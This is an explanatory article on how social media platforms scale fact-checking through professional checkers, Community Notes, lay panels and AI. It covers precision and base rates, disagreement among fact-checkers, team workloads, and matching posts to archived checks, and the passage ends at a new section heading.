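# Scaling fact-checking on social media with professional, crowdsourced and automated labels

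## What a fact-checking label is and how its accuracy is measured

A fact-checking label is a mark or piece of text that a social media platform attaches to a post to tell readers about its accuracy. It can be a single word such as "False", a warning that readers must click through to see a picture, or a few sentences with a link to a source. Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers at the end of 2016. Since then, platforms have also turned to volunteers among their own users and to language models, the AI systems that produce text. One reason is that professional fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people post. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reports that there were 439 professional fact-checking projects across 111 countries in May 2024.

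### From a false post to a label

A claim is a statement that evidence can show to be true or false. In 2022, for example, a rumour spread in the United States that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. Suppose a user posts the rumour, adds that petrol has never cost more, and calls Congress a disgrace. The post contains two claims, one about the pay rise and one about the petrol price. Calling Congress a disgrace is an opinion, which fact-checkers can't prove or disprove.

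First, a person or a program has to notice the post. Facebook's software has looked for signals such as comments expressing disbelief, reports from users, and pages with a record of sharing misinformation. A checker then picks a claim, looks for evidence, and reaches a verdict on the claim. The evidence here is that congressional salaries had not changed since 2009, although the 2022 spending bill did increase lawmakers' office budgets. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, record that the American fact-checking organisations Snopes and PolitiFact reached slightly different verdicts. Snopes rated the pay rise "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because of the office budgets.

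A verdict exists even if no platform shows it. The label is whatever the platform puts on the post. A label that gives a short written correction or added context with sources is called a note. A note on this post might read: "Congressional salaries have not changed since 2009. The 2022 bill raised office budgets." A note doesn't need a verdict word, and most notes written by users don't include one. Neither the verdict nor the note addresses the petrol claim, which may well be true.

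Labels come from professionals, crowds or models. A professional fact-checker is a person or organisation whose job is to check public claims under published standards, such as the code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network. In Meta's programme, these organisations supply the verdict and Meta decides what happens to the post. The digital rights group Derechos Digitales stressed in its *Comentarios a Consejo Asesor de Contenido de Meta sobre notas comunitarias* (2025) that fact-checkers never removed posts or punished accounts.

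Crowds produce labels in two ways. In a lay panel, ordinary people rate the accuracy of the same item, and the organizer averages their ratings. Under Community Notes, which began on X and which Meta has copied, users write notes and rate notes written by others. Meta limits notes to 500 characters and requires a link to a source, according to its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026. A note appears only if people who have disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful.

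On X, a user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the platform's AI assistant, answers in the thread, usually within seconds. This is an automated verdict because no human approves the answer first. With an AI note writer, by contrast, an automated account submits notes and human raters accept or reject them.

Labels also differ in whether they limit a post's reach. Under its fact-checking partnership, Facebook reduced the reach of posts that checkers had debunked, whereas a community note on Meta's platforms does not affect reach. A wrong verdict from a fact-checker therefore harms a post's author more than a wrong note does, and a correct verdict does more to limit the post's spread.

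### Platform programmes since 2016

Facebook, whose parent company is now Meta, launched its partnership with fact-checking organisations in December 2016. By April 2018 the partnership was active in ten countries and open only to organisations that had signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network, which the journalism institute Poynter hosts (Poynter, 2018).

Twitter, now X, instead crowdsourced its labels through a programme called Birdwatch, which it launched in early 2021 and later renamed Community Notes. The programme's public archive starts on 28 January 2021. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) counted 3,133,544 notes and about 235 million ratings in the release of 1 October 2026.

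In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using third-party fact-checkers in the United States. It alleged that they were biased, which the fact-checkers disputed. It tested Community Notes in March and, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* (2025), formally replaced the American fact-checking programme with them in April. TikTok, with a feature called Footnotes, and the Chinese platform Weibo moved in the same direction to a lesser extent.

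On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, including Mexico and Argentina. The test excludes Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region. People in the 16 countries can sign up as contributors, but Meta shows no notes to the public during the test, and its professional fact-checking programme continues. Meta intends to publish notes and drop the fact-checkers there once it is confident that the product works, but it has given no date. The Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) also reports that Meta's Oversight Board warned in March against replacing fact-checkers with Community Notes outside the United States.

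### Accuracy, speed, coverage and acceptance

Meta's evidence that the American programme is working consists mostly of counts of contributors and notes. In September 2025 it reported about 70,000 contributors and 15,000 written notes, of which it had published about 6%. A year later it reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes. Franco Piccato, director of the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado, objected in an interview with CIVICUS, *'Fact-checking is not censorship, but a tool to provide context and evidence'* (2026), that such figures measure reach but don't establish whether less disinformation circulates. Counting notes also doesn't measure whether they were right or what share of the false posts they covered.

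Four measures are better for comparing methods. Accuracy is how often the labels are right. Speed is how soon a label appears after a post is published. Coverage is the share of false posts that matter that get any label. Acceptance is whether people see a label's source as legitimate and change their beliefs or sharing because of the label.

Coverage is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody has a list of all the false posts on a platform. Wack and Warren approximated one with a sample of 29,294 posts that X users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Contributors wrote at least one note on 15.6% of these posts, and X displayed a note on 3.3% (968 posts). The 3.3% figure understates coverage, since many of the posts were accurate. But Grok called about 9,260 of them false, and even if all 968 posts with displayed notes were among those, coverage of the posts Grok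 judged false would have been only about 10%.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

In everyday use, accuracy means the share of all decisions that are right. For labels this number misleads badly, because false posts are a small minority of all posts. Evaluators therefore use more specific measures:

- The base rate is the share of all posts that are false before any checking.
- Recall is the share of the false posts that get labelled.
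- The false-alarm rate is the share of the true posts that get labelled by mistake.
- Precision is the share of the posts labelled false that really are false.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 posts with a base rate of 1%, 10,000 are false and 990,000 are true. A labeller with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag 9,000 of the false posts and 49,500 of the true ones. Only 9,000 of its 58,500 flags would be correct, a precision of about 15%.

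This labeller decides correctly on 949,500 posts out of a million, or about 95%. A labeller that never flagged anything would be correct on 99%, because only 1% of the posts should be flagged, so a high share of correct decisions doesn't show that a labeller is good at finding those posts.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

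To reach 90% precision with 9,000 correct flags, the labeller can wrongly flag only 1,000 of the 990,000 true posts. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about one-fiftieth of the original 5%. Better recall would hardly help. If the labeller caught every false post but still flagged 5% of the true ones, its precision would rise only to 17%.

The base rate matters as much as the labeller's own quality. The table keeps recall at 90% throughout.

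| Share of posts that are false | Precision at a 5% false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |

A platform can raise the base rate by choosing which posts the labeller sees. Among the doubted posts on which Grok gave a plain answer, it judged 51.4% true and the rest false, so a queue of such posts would have a base rate close to that in the bottom row of the table, where a mediocre labeller does well. This reduces coverage, because a false post that nobody doubts never enters the queue. For the same reason, recall in a test can be much higher than coverage on a platform. A model that catches 90% of the false posts it reads, but reads a random tenth of the feed, covers 9% of the false posts in the feed.

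Test results need the same caution, because developers often evaluate their systems on the archives of fact-checking organisations, which consist mainly of false claims. Lee and colleagues found that only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's ended in "True" or "Mostly True". If everything below "Mostly True" counts as false, the labeller in the example would have a precision above 99% on PolitiFact's archive, but 15% on the open feed.

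Accuracy can be much higher than precision, as it was for a program that Lee and colleagues wrote to find claims that two organisations had both checked. They tested it on 1,178 claims, of which 77 had a true match. Its accuracy was 96%, but its precision was 75% and its recall 69%. A program that never reported a match would have been 93% accurate, because most claims had no match.

### Fact-checkers as the standard of truth

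These calculations all require knowing which posts are false. Researchers treat professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the truth and report how often a crowd or a model agrees with them. A better reference is hard to think of, but these verdicts have flaws that affect every accuracy figure based on them.

Fact-checkers give their verdicts on different scales. PolitiFact uses six steps from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the Washington Post's Fact Checker awards one to four Pinocchios, and Snopes adds categories such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" to a five-point scale. Some organisations, including Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy, write a verdict of a sentence or more, which lets them specify which part of a claim is wrong, according to *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study with fact-checkers. Scoring a model against all of these verdicts requires converting them to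 one scale, which is partly a matter of judgment. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) also criticises simple true/false schemes because a claim can be technically accurate and still mislead. *VeriTaS* (2026), a test collection for automated fact-checking, addresses this by scoring separately whether any pictures or videos are authentic, whether they appear in their proper context, whether the claim is true, and whether missing context creates a false impression. A claim counts as intact if it is true, any pictures or videos with it appear in their proper context, and no missing context creates a false impression.

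Fact-checkers also choose different claims, so their verdicts can rarely be compared. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that both had rated only about one statement in ten. Lee and colleagues found a match at PolitiFact for 6.4% of the claims that Snopes had checked. The overlap grows when one organisation tries to check everything, as the Post did for Donald Trump's first presidency, logging 30,573 false or misleading statements. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, searched that database for the Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse and found 77.4% of them. In their random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, Snopes had covered 8 and FactCheck.org 21.

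When fact-checkers rated the same claim, they agreed about two-thirds of the time in two studies summarised in *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025). In Lim's data, 1,503 fact-checks from two organisations contained 77 overlapping statements, and the organisations gave the same verdict on 49 of them (64%). They agreed often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less often in the middle of the scale. In the other study, five Brazilian organisations agreed on 97 of 142 overlapping checks (68%) during the 2022 presidential election.

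Raw percentages somewhat overstate how well fact-checkers agree, since two people who each called 80% of claims false at random would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting 0 as the agreement expected by chance and 1 as perfect agreement. Lim reported a kappa of 0.52 and called this well below what social scientists accept when they code data, in a working paper whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017).

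Lee and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion from a larger sample. Their program found 749 claims by Snopes with a match at PolitiFact between 2016 and August 2022. The ratings were identical for 521 of them (69.6%). The researchers then read the other 228 pairs and sorted them by cause:

- In 98 pairs, Snopes had used a finer category that PolitiFact lacks.
- In 59, the two had focused on different aspects, as with the pay rise.
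- In 57, the claims only looked alike. One said that five people died in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, the other that only one person died that day.
- In 13, Snopes had found the claim unproven while PolitiFact rated it false.
- In one, they contradicted each other, over whether Ben Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship.

People tend to quote the figure of one contradiction in 749, but it deserves some suspicion. The researchers inspected only the pairs that disagreed. If their program was as precise on the full archive as in its test, about a quarter of the 749 matches, or some 190 pairs, were false matches. The researchers found 57 of these among the disagreements. The remaining 130 or so would be among the 521 agreements, where two different claims both happened to be false. A difference in focus may also be reasonable, but it still produces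 two different labels on the same post. The study is good evidence that Snopes and PolitiFact seldom reach opposite conclusions, but weaker evidence that a platform would get the same label from either.

Markowitz and colleagues also found that fact-checkers agreed more on whether a statement was false than on how false it was. The Washington Post's Pinocchios and PolitiFact's ratings had a correlation of only 0.45, yet just one of the 64 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated "True" or "Mostly True" appeared in the Post's database. Because that database leaves out statements the Post had found true, the researchers could not test whether the Post accepted any that PolitiFact rejected.

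Measured agreement is lower when researchers give every checker the same material. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) gave three professional fact-checkers 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged, to rate as true, misleading, false or can't tell. All three chose the same rating for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Kappa was 0.38. The checkers' ratings on a finer accuracy scale had an average correlation of 0.62 across all articles and 0.56 for political ones. In a later study of Grok, which Wack and Warren cite, three hired checkers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

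Any two of Allen and colleagues' checkers agreed on about 63% of the articles, which differs only modestly from the raw agreement in the matched samples. The difference is clearer in kappa, and clearest in flat contradictions, which are rare in the matched samples. Selection explains much of this. PolitiFact looks for a verifiable fact before it starts, so a claim that two organisations both chose and finished checking is likely to be prominent and possible to settle. Facebook's algorithms applied no such filter, and the three checkers had to rate every article they were given. A matched claim is also a single sentence that an editor has already extracted, whereas an article leaves each checker to decide which of its statements matters most. Organisations also read each other's checks, and when they do, their verdicts are not independent. When Snopes had rated a rumour about the rapper DMX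 and a COVID-19 vaccine "Unproven", PolitiFact cited that check three days later in its own article, which rated the rumour "False". A platform that sends its checkers a queue of flagged posts should expect agreement closer to Allen and colleagues' figures than to one contradiction in 749 matched claims.

Experts also disagree when they only have to choose between true and false. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, expert evaluators given that choice had an agreement score of 0.39, where 0 again means chance level. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 cases in which an AI judge had called a claim false and the experts had called it true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Measuring the AI's precision against the experts' original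 verdicts would have counted all of these as wrong flags.

Errors in the reference therefore limit how precisely anyone can measure a labeller's accuracy. The labeller in the worked example needs a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which nobody can confirm on contested posts if the reference is wrong more than one time in a thousand. Similarly, a model that agrees with a single checker 65% of the time is not necessarily wrong on the other 35%, because a second professional might have agreed no more often. Allen and colleagues addressed this by having several checkers rate every item and using the agreement among them as the benchmark for everyone else.

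## Why professional fact-checking is slow, and how far one check can be reused

Having several professionals rate every item makes a better benchmark, but it multiplies the work, which is already substantial for a single check. For *True or False*, Micallef, Armacost and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 fact-checkers from 19 countries. All 21 said a lack of resources was a problem, and 11 mentioned the time it takes to produce a check. For *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*, Juneja and Mitra (2022) interviewed 26 people from 16 fact-checking teams and organisations. Both sets of interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, before checkers had today's language models, and both rely on people's descriptions of their own work. They are better evidence of why each stage is slow than of how many hours it takes.

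### The stages of a professional check

Monitoring takes up part of every day and is never finished. Checkers follow politicians' speeches, keep lists of accounts that have spread falsehoods before, and try search terms until they find something useful. Many in Africa, Asia and Latin America also run WhatsApp numbers where readers can forward messages, because outsiders can't search private chats. Meta's partners have a dashboard of posts that its software has flagged. One checker in Argentina told Micallef and colleagues that a person can't manage more than about 300 reader requests a day. Even a request about an old rumour takes time, because someone has to find the earlier check and send it.

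A checker usually gets a claim approved by pitching it to an editor with a plan for testing it. The editors in Juneja and Mitra's study considered how prominent the speaker was, how many people might believe the claim, how much harm it could do, and whether records or data could settle it. They also turned down claims that few people had seen, since a published check can spread an obscure rumour. Some of the delay is therefore deliberate. *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) found that, on average, a claim had already received 35% of its attention when the first check appeared.

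Once the editor agrees, the checker saves a copy of the post, because authors often delete a false claim after someone challenges it. The checker then looks for the source of the claim. A checker in Kazakhstan described tracing a claim that a Canadian think tank had ranked Hong Kong's police the sixth most reliable in the world. He had to find out whether the think tank existed, whether it was really Canadian or only registered in Canada, and whether it had published such a study. Then he had to read the study to see how many countries it covered and what criteria it used. A checker who skips these steps may refute something the source never said.

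Thirteen of Micallef and colleagues' interviewees had difficulty finding a claim's origin or history, and 11 had difficulty analysing audio, pictures or video. One team learned that a clip was incomplete only by luck, because a commenter had posted a link to the full video. AI-generated video makes this stage harder. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, quotes a cybersecurity adviser who thinks AI-made fakes are already undetectable. If he is right, checkers can't rely on visible flaws and have to establish who filmed or made a video.

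Of the steps in a fact-check, finding evidence varies most in how long it takes. Professionals look for more than one primary source, such as official statistics, court records or research papers. In some countries the government doesn't publish the relevant data, or doesn't update them. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) compares professionals with volunteers, who often relied on a general understanding of the topic. For a claim about purchases, a professional would check the year, see how the figures count shop and online sales, and break them down by country. The volunteers' times fell into two clusters, a fast one for claims that common sense seemed to settle, such as a shark swimming on a Houston freeway, and a slow one for claims that needed investigation. An average time per check therefore describes few actual checks.

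Seventeen of the 21 checkers consulted data or outside experts, and many contacted the person who had made the claim. A checker may wait days for a reply to an email that took minutes to write. One fact-checker at a publishing house told Juneja and Mitra that she starts with any claim that requires a public records request, to leave as much time as possible for the answer. Waiting delays the label but has less effect on a team's monthly output, because checkers can work on something else while they wait.

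The checker then chooses a verdict and writes the article, with links to all the sources, because the International Fact-Checking Network's code requires that others can replicate the finding. After finishing the research, the checker in Kazakhstan needed about half an hour to write the article and another half hour to edit and publish it. Larger organisations take longer. In Juneja and Mitra's study, a check went through two or three rounds of copy editing, each with a different editor. The first editor tests whether the evidence supports the verdict and can send the article back. One such editor reads a check three times before changing anything.

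Fact-checkers have good reason not to skip these rounds, because mistakes can have serious consequences. The verdict may reduce the reach of someone's post, and 20.4% of organisations faced legal action over their journalism in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025*.

When staff publish a fact-checking article, they also turn it into videos or graphics, translate it, and add ClaimReview, a standard markup that lets companies such as Google index the check. If the verdict is "false", they ask the person who made the claim to correct it. Users can later dispute a rating with the fact-checker who gave it, which can create more work.

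Few sources estimate how long the whole process takes. Nieman Lab's *Can crowdsourcing scale fact-checking up, up, up?* (2018) reports that editors at TruthSquad, an early crowdsourcing trial, spent up to two days on each quote. A check for Facebook can be shorter than an ordinary article because partners usually check only one claim from a post.

### How many claims a team can check

Most professional fact-checking teams are small. The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed its members in February 2026 and received answers from 141 organisations in 71 countries, 77.5% of its signatories. Of these, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 35.5% had five or fewer. Three-quarters had budgets under $500,000 in 2025. That year, 38.3% cut staff and 23.4% added staff. According to *Disinformation Detected in the EU* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory,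 32 organisations in its network published 1,361 fact-checking articles in June 2026, or about 43 each.

The calculation below shows how a figure like 43 could arise. All the hours are assumptions, chosen to give a total somewhat below TruthSquad's two days.

| Stage | Assumed working hours | Assumed waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and pitching the claim | 1 | Until an editor decides |
| Archiving the post and tracing its origin | 2 | Little |
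| Finding primary evidence | 4 | Weeks, if an agency has to release records |
| Contacting the speaker and experts | 1 | A day or more |
| Agreeing a verdict and writing | 1.5 | Little |
| Editing | 2 | Until each editor is free |
| Publishing and requesting a correction | 0.5 | None |
| **Total** | **12** | |

Suppose five people share this work, each for 20 eight-hour days a month, for a total of 800 hours. If monitoring and reader messages take a quarter of that time, the remaining 600 hours are enough for 50 checks. This is close to EDMO's average, but the match is weak evidence because the organisations in that network differ greatly in size.

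Suppose the team gets 300 reader requests a day, or 9,000 a month, and one in ten raises a different claim that the team could check. The team can check 50 of those 900 claims, fewer than 6%. Checking them all would require 18 times as many hours. If software halved the time for every stage, the team would still reach only 11%.

The number of teams isn't growing to meet the demand either. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries and 70 languages on 1 June 2026. The count peaked at 464 in 2024, including projects the lab identified only later. In 2025 ten projects opened and more than 30 stopped publishing, the first year in which closures outnumbered openings three to one. The Washington Post ended its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years. The field has shrunk only slightly from its peak, and it still has more than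 twice as many projects as at the end of 2016.

Money is a large part of the reason professional fact-checking is slow. Meta's fact-checking programme supplied an average of 34.3% of surveyed organisations' revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% the year before. Among the 85 organisations that answered a further question about the programme, 37.7% got more than half their income from it. Only 22.6% of organisations described their finances as sustainable. Fewer organisations covered each topic on the survey's list than in 2024. The share covering climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%.

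Orsek (2025) argued in *The Future of Fact-Checking Isn’t Either/Or — It’s Both* that professional fact-checking relies on slow, manual processes and can't scale without new technology. He had a commercial interest in this conclusion because he was managing director of Logically Facts, which combined AI with human checkers. Ryan reports that the company stopped publishing later that year after losing its revenue from Meta and TikTok. Its history supports only part of Orsek's argument, since better tools reduce the hours each check takes but the remaining hours still have to be paid for.

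In the network's survey, 53.3% of organisations said they had integrated AI into their workflow, most often for research (77.4%) and translation (55.5%). This may well have shortened the evidence stage since the 2020 and 2021 interviews. It does less to reduce the wait for replies or the delay when editors wait until a rumour has spread.

### Finding and ranking claims

These calculations treat each claim as a separate job, but platforms label posts, and many posts repeat the same claim. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) argues for using one article to answer every repeat of a claim. Organisations such as PolitiFact, Snopes and Full Fact have each checked thousands or tens of thousands of claims, and false claims are often repeated after being refuted. If software can recognise the repeats, a platform could use 50 checks a month to label far more than 50 posts.

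The software first has to find the claims, a step called claim detection. It converts everything to text, transcribing speech or reading the words in a picture where necessary. It then splits the text into sentences, and a trained model estimates whether each one states something that evidence could settle. In the earlier example of the angry post about Congress, the model should pick out the 21% pay rise and the petrol price, and leave out the sentence calling Congress a disgrace.

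People used to do all of this by hand. During the 2015 British election, 120 Full Fact volunteers went through each day's media output and extracted the claims. Full Fact later set up an automated fact-checking team. Micallef and colleagues interviewed two checkers from a British organisation whose software transcribes live broadcasts and extracts checkable claims. One checker found the transcript more useful than rewinding the recording.

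Detection produces more claims than fact-checkers can handle, so they rank the claims by check-worthiness, an estimate of how useful a check would be. A simple score could multiply the number of people likely to see the claim, the chance that it is false, and a weight for harm. If the pay-rise rumour will reach 200,000 people, has a 70% chance of being false, and has a harm weight of 1, it scores 140,000. A fake cancer cure that will reach 30,000 people, with a 90% chance of being false and a harm weight of 10, scores 270,000 and ranks higher. The ranking depends heavily on the harm weight, which is an editorial judgment that data cannot settle.

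Besides users' reports, Meta's software takes into account how fast a post is spreading, and during major news events it also groups posts by keyword. Partners still decide what to check, and experience gives some support to their caution about rankings. A Washington Post editor told Juneja and Mitra that automated alerts from the Duke Reporters' Lab had helped the paper find something to check perhaps ten times in several years. A system can identify checkable sentences correctly and still be of little use if most are trivial or already familiar to the editor.

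### Matching posts to finished checks

Claim matching looks for posts that repeat a claim someone has already checked, so that the platform can reuse the verdict. Exact copies are easy. Software can compare a compact fingerprint of each picture or text with those in the archive. Paraphrases require a comparison of meaning, which usually works as follows:

1. A language model turns each checked claim into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions.
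2. The same model turns each new post, or each claim taken from it, into a vector.
3. A program computes the cosine similarity between the post's vector and those in the archive.
4. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the pair becomes a candidate match. Otherwise the system treats the claim as new.
5. A second model or a person examines the candidates, at least the borderline ones, before the platform applies a label.

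For two vectors *a* and *b*,

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

With only three numbers per vector, the checked claim might be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a post repeating it (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. A post about petrol, with the vector (0, 0.6, 0.8), has a similarity of 0.36 to the checked claim. A threshold of 0.85 would match only the first post to the claim.

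The right threshold depends on how the matches will be used. *Specious Sites* (2023), a study of how stories spread across unreliable news websites, used a low threshold of 0.60 to link passages from fact-checks to articles. It aimed to give fact-checkers as many opportunities as possible, so missing a match was worse than suggesting a bad one. A platform that labels posts automatically needs a higher threshold because wrong matches are the more serious error.

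No similarity threshold solves the problem of a post that reverses the claim's meaning. Suppose the archive contains the claim "Members of Congress voted themselves a 21% pay rise", with the verdict "False". The similarity scores below are invented but typical of this problem.

| New post | Similarity | Should it get the "False" label? |
|---|---|---|
| "Congress just voted itself a 21% pay rise!" | 0.95 | Yes |
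| "No, Congress did not vote itself a 21% pay rise." | 0.91 | No, it is a correction |
| "Lawmakers have hiked their own salaries by a fifth." | 0.74 | Yes |
| "Congress raised its office budgets in 2022." | 0.70 | No, it is true |

A similarity threshold of 0.85 labels the correction "False" and misses the paraphrase. Raising the threshold to 0.93 avoids mislabelling the correction but still misses the paraphrase. Lowering it to 0.72 catches the paraphrase but mislabels the correction again. The correction has nearly the same words and topic as the rumour, and vector similarity reflects these more than a single "not".

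The remedy is to compare each candidate with what the check found, which here is that congressional salaries had not changed since 2009. The first and third posts contradict that finding, the second agrees with it, and the fourth concerns something else. *Specious Sites* added a model that sorts pairs by whether the fact-check supports the article, refutes it, or doesn't contain enough information. A current language model can make the same comparison from a plain instruction. Running one on every pair of posts and checks would waste computation, so the similarity search, which needs less, first selects the candidates for the model to read.

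Other errors are harder to catch at this step. A small change of detail can make a different claim, as with the two statements about deaths in the Capitol riot that Lee and colleagues' program matched by mistake. A false claim can also become true. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* gives the example of an infection rate figure that is wrong today but right next week. A stored verdict therefore needs a date and, for some claims, an expiry date. If a checker rejected only the caption of a genuine photograph, the verdict does not apply when another user posts the same photograph with a correct caption.

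Even a low rate of false matches can make many labels wrong, because most posts don't repeat a checked claim. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million repeat one and the software finds 800 of them. If it also wrongly matches one in a thousand of the other posts, it produces 999 false matches, and only 44% of its labels are right. If it wrongly matches one in ten thousand, the share of correct labels rises to 89%.

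Human review can remove many of these errors in little time, because the reviewer only has to compare the post with the earlier finding, not investigate the claim again. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to decide whether a post repeats a checked claim, they could review 1,440 candidate posts in the 12 hours assumed for a new check.

### Meta's reuse of its partners' verdicts

Meta applies this principle cautiously. Its software looks for content that is identical or nearly identical to something a partner has rated, and labels it automatically. If the rating was "False", "Altered" or "Partly false", it also shows the copy to fewer people. Accounts that repeatedly share content rated "False" or "Altered" can stop being recommended and lose advertising income. With penalties like these, a wrong match does real damage, so Meta has good reason to sacrifice recall for precision, even though its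 software may then miss a reworded version of a debunked post.

Even with this narrow matching, one fact-check can be used to label many posts. In its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for July to December 2025, Meta counted more than 17 million pieces of content on Facebook in the European Economic Area that carried a fact-checking label. It had used more than 120,000 of its partners' articles to label them, an average of about 140 posts per article. The article counts for individual countries add up to about 860,000, so the average article was used to label content in about seven countries.

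A new check does not necessarily label 140 posts, because most of the 120,000 articles must be older or written by partners outside the European Union. Meta lists about 30 partner organisations in the EU, and they could hardly have written that many in those six months, since each would have needed to write more than 600 a month. The 32 organisations in EDMO's network averaged 43 each in June 2026, a rate that would produce about 8,200 in half a year. One heading in the report suggests that partners wrote all 120,000 during the six months, but the report defines the figure as articles "used" to label content, which is consistent with many of them being older or from elsewhere.

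This strengthens the case for reuse in one respect, since old checks evidently still label posts long after publication. If the 17 million posts had depended on only 8,200 new articles, each article would have covered about 2,000 posts on average. That figure only roughly indicates what an archive adds, because EDMO's network and Meta's partners are not the same organisations.

The average also leaves out articles that never matched a post, and a few viral hoaxes may account for much of the total. Results vary by platform too. Meta labelled only about 280,000 pieces of content on Instagram, about a sixtieth of the Facebook figure, although Instagram had more monthly users in the EU (289 million against 263 million). The 17 million posts could be most of the repeats of checked claims on Facebook or a small fraction of them, because these counts don't include repeats that went unlabelled.

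### New claims

Matching changes which claims are worth checking. Imagine that 1,000 false claims circulate in a month, in 100,000 posts altogether. The 50 most repeated claims account for 60,000 of the posts, and the other 950 share the remaining 40,000. A team that can make 50 checks, with software that finds 80% of the repeats, gets very different results depending on its choices:

| How the team uses its 50 checks | Posts labelled | Coverage |
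|---|---|---|
| One post per check, no matching | 50 | 0.05% |
| 50 claims at random, with matching | 4,000 | 4% |
| The 50 most repeated claims, with matching | 48,000 | 48% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a few claims account for most of the posts. Choosing which claims to check matters as much as matching posts to existing checks, and the last row applies only if the team can tell in advance which claims will spread. Editors have to choose while a rumour is still growing. *Specious Sites* found that fact-checkers often did well at addressing stories near their peak but tended not to check those that had only begun to spread.

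Matching removes most of the repeated labour for claims that people have already checked. Readers can get an automatic answer, the platform can label copies without a new investigation, and a check in one country can help in another. The remaining limits are the matcher's errors and reworded versions of old claims, and both should become less of a problem as models get better at comparing meanings.

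A new claim has no earlier fact-check to reuse. During a flood or a shooting, the first false posts may appear before any reliable account exists. Software that matches posts to archived fact-checks can at best find no match, and it may wrongly attach a check from an earlier disaster to a picture of the current one. Someone still has to trace the source, find evidence and decide what that evidence supports.

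Matching does free some time for that work. In the illustrative team, monitoring and reader messages took 200 hours a month. If matching halved that time, the team could use the 100 hours saved for about eight more checks. It would then investigate 58 of the 900 claims its readers had sent in, instead of 50.

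## Asking panels of lay people to rate accuracy

A professional may need days to investigate a new claim, but an ordinary reader can give an opinion on it in under a minute. A lay panel's average can be good even if most of its members' opinions are poor. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021) retells the classic example, a 1907 report by the statistician Francis Galton on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. Nobody guessed the exact weight, but the average guess was one pound off.

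### Independent and shared errors

Averaging works because people who guess too high offset people who guess too low, but it can't remove an error that everyone makes. If an ox's thick coat makes everyone guess its weight 50 pounds too high, the average will also be 50 pounds too high, however many people take part. Judging news is more prone to shared errors than guessing weights, because people write false news to mislead, and a convincing fake misleads many readers in the same direction.

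Each rater's error on an article has a part that all the raters share and a part that is personal. Let *σ*² be the variance of one rater's error and *ρ* the correlation between the errors of any two raters. The shared part then has variance *ρσ*² and the personal part (1 − *ρ*)*σ*². Averaging over *n* raters divides only the personal part by *n*:

variance of the mean = *ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*n*.

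Suppose people rate articles on a seven-point scale and a single rater's typical error, *σ*, is 1.5 points. The table gives the typical error of the panel's average, which is the square root of its variance.

| Raters | Errors independent (*ρ* = 0) | Errors partly shared (*ρ* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.67 |

If raters' errors are independent, going from 10 to 30 raters removes over 40% of the remaining error. If the errors have a correlation of only 0.2, it removes about 10%, and no number of raters can bring the error below 0.67. Recruiting people who make different mistakes then helps more than adding similar raters, which is an argument for politically balanced panels. Members of an all-Republican panel share partisan errors, which including Democrats with the opposite errors would partly cancel.

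### Headline ratings of flagged articles

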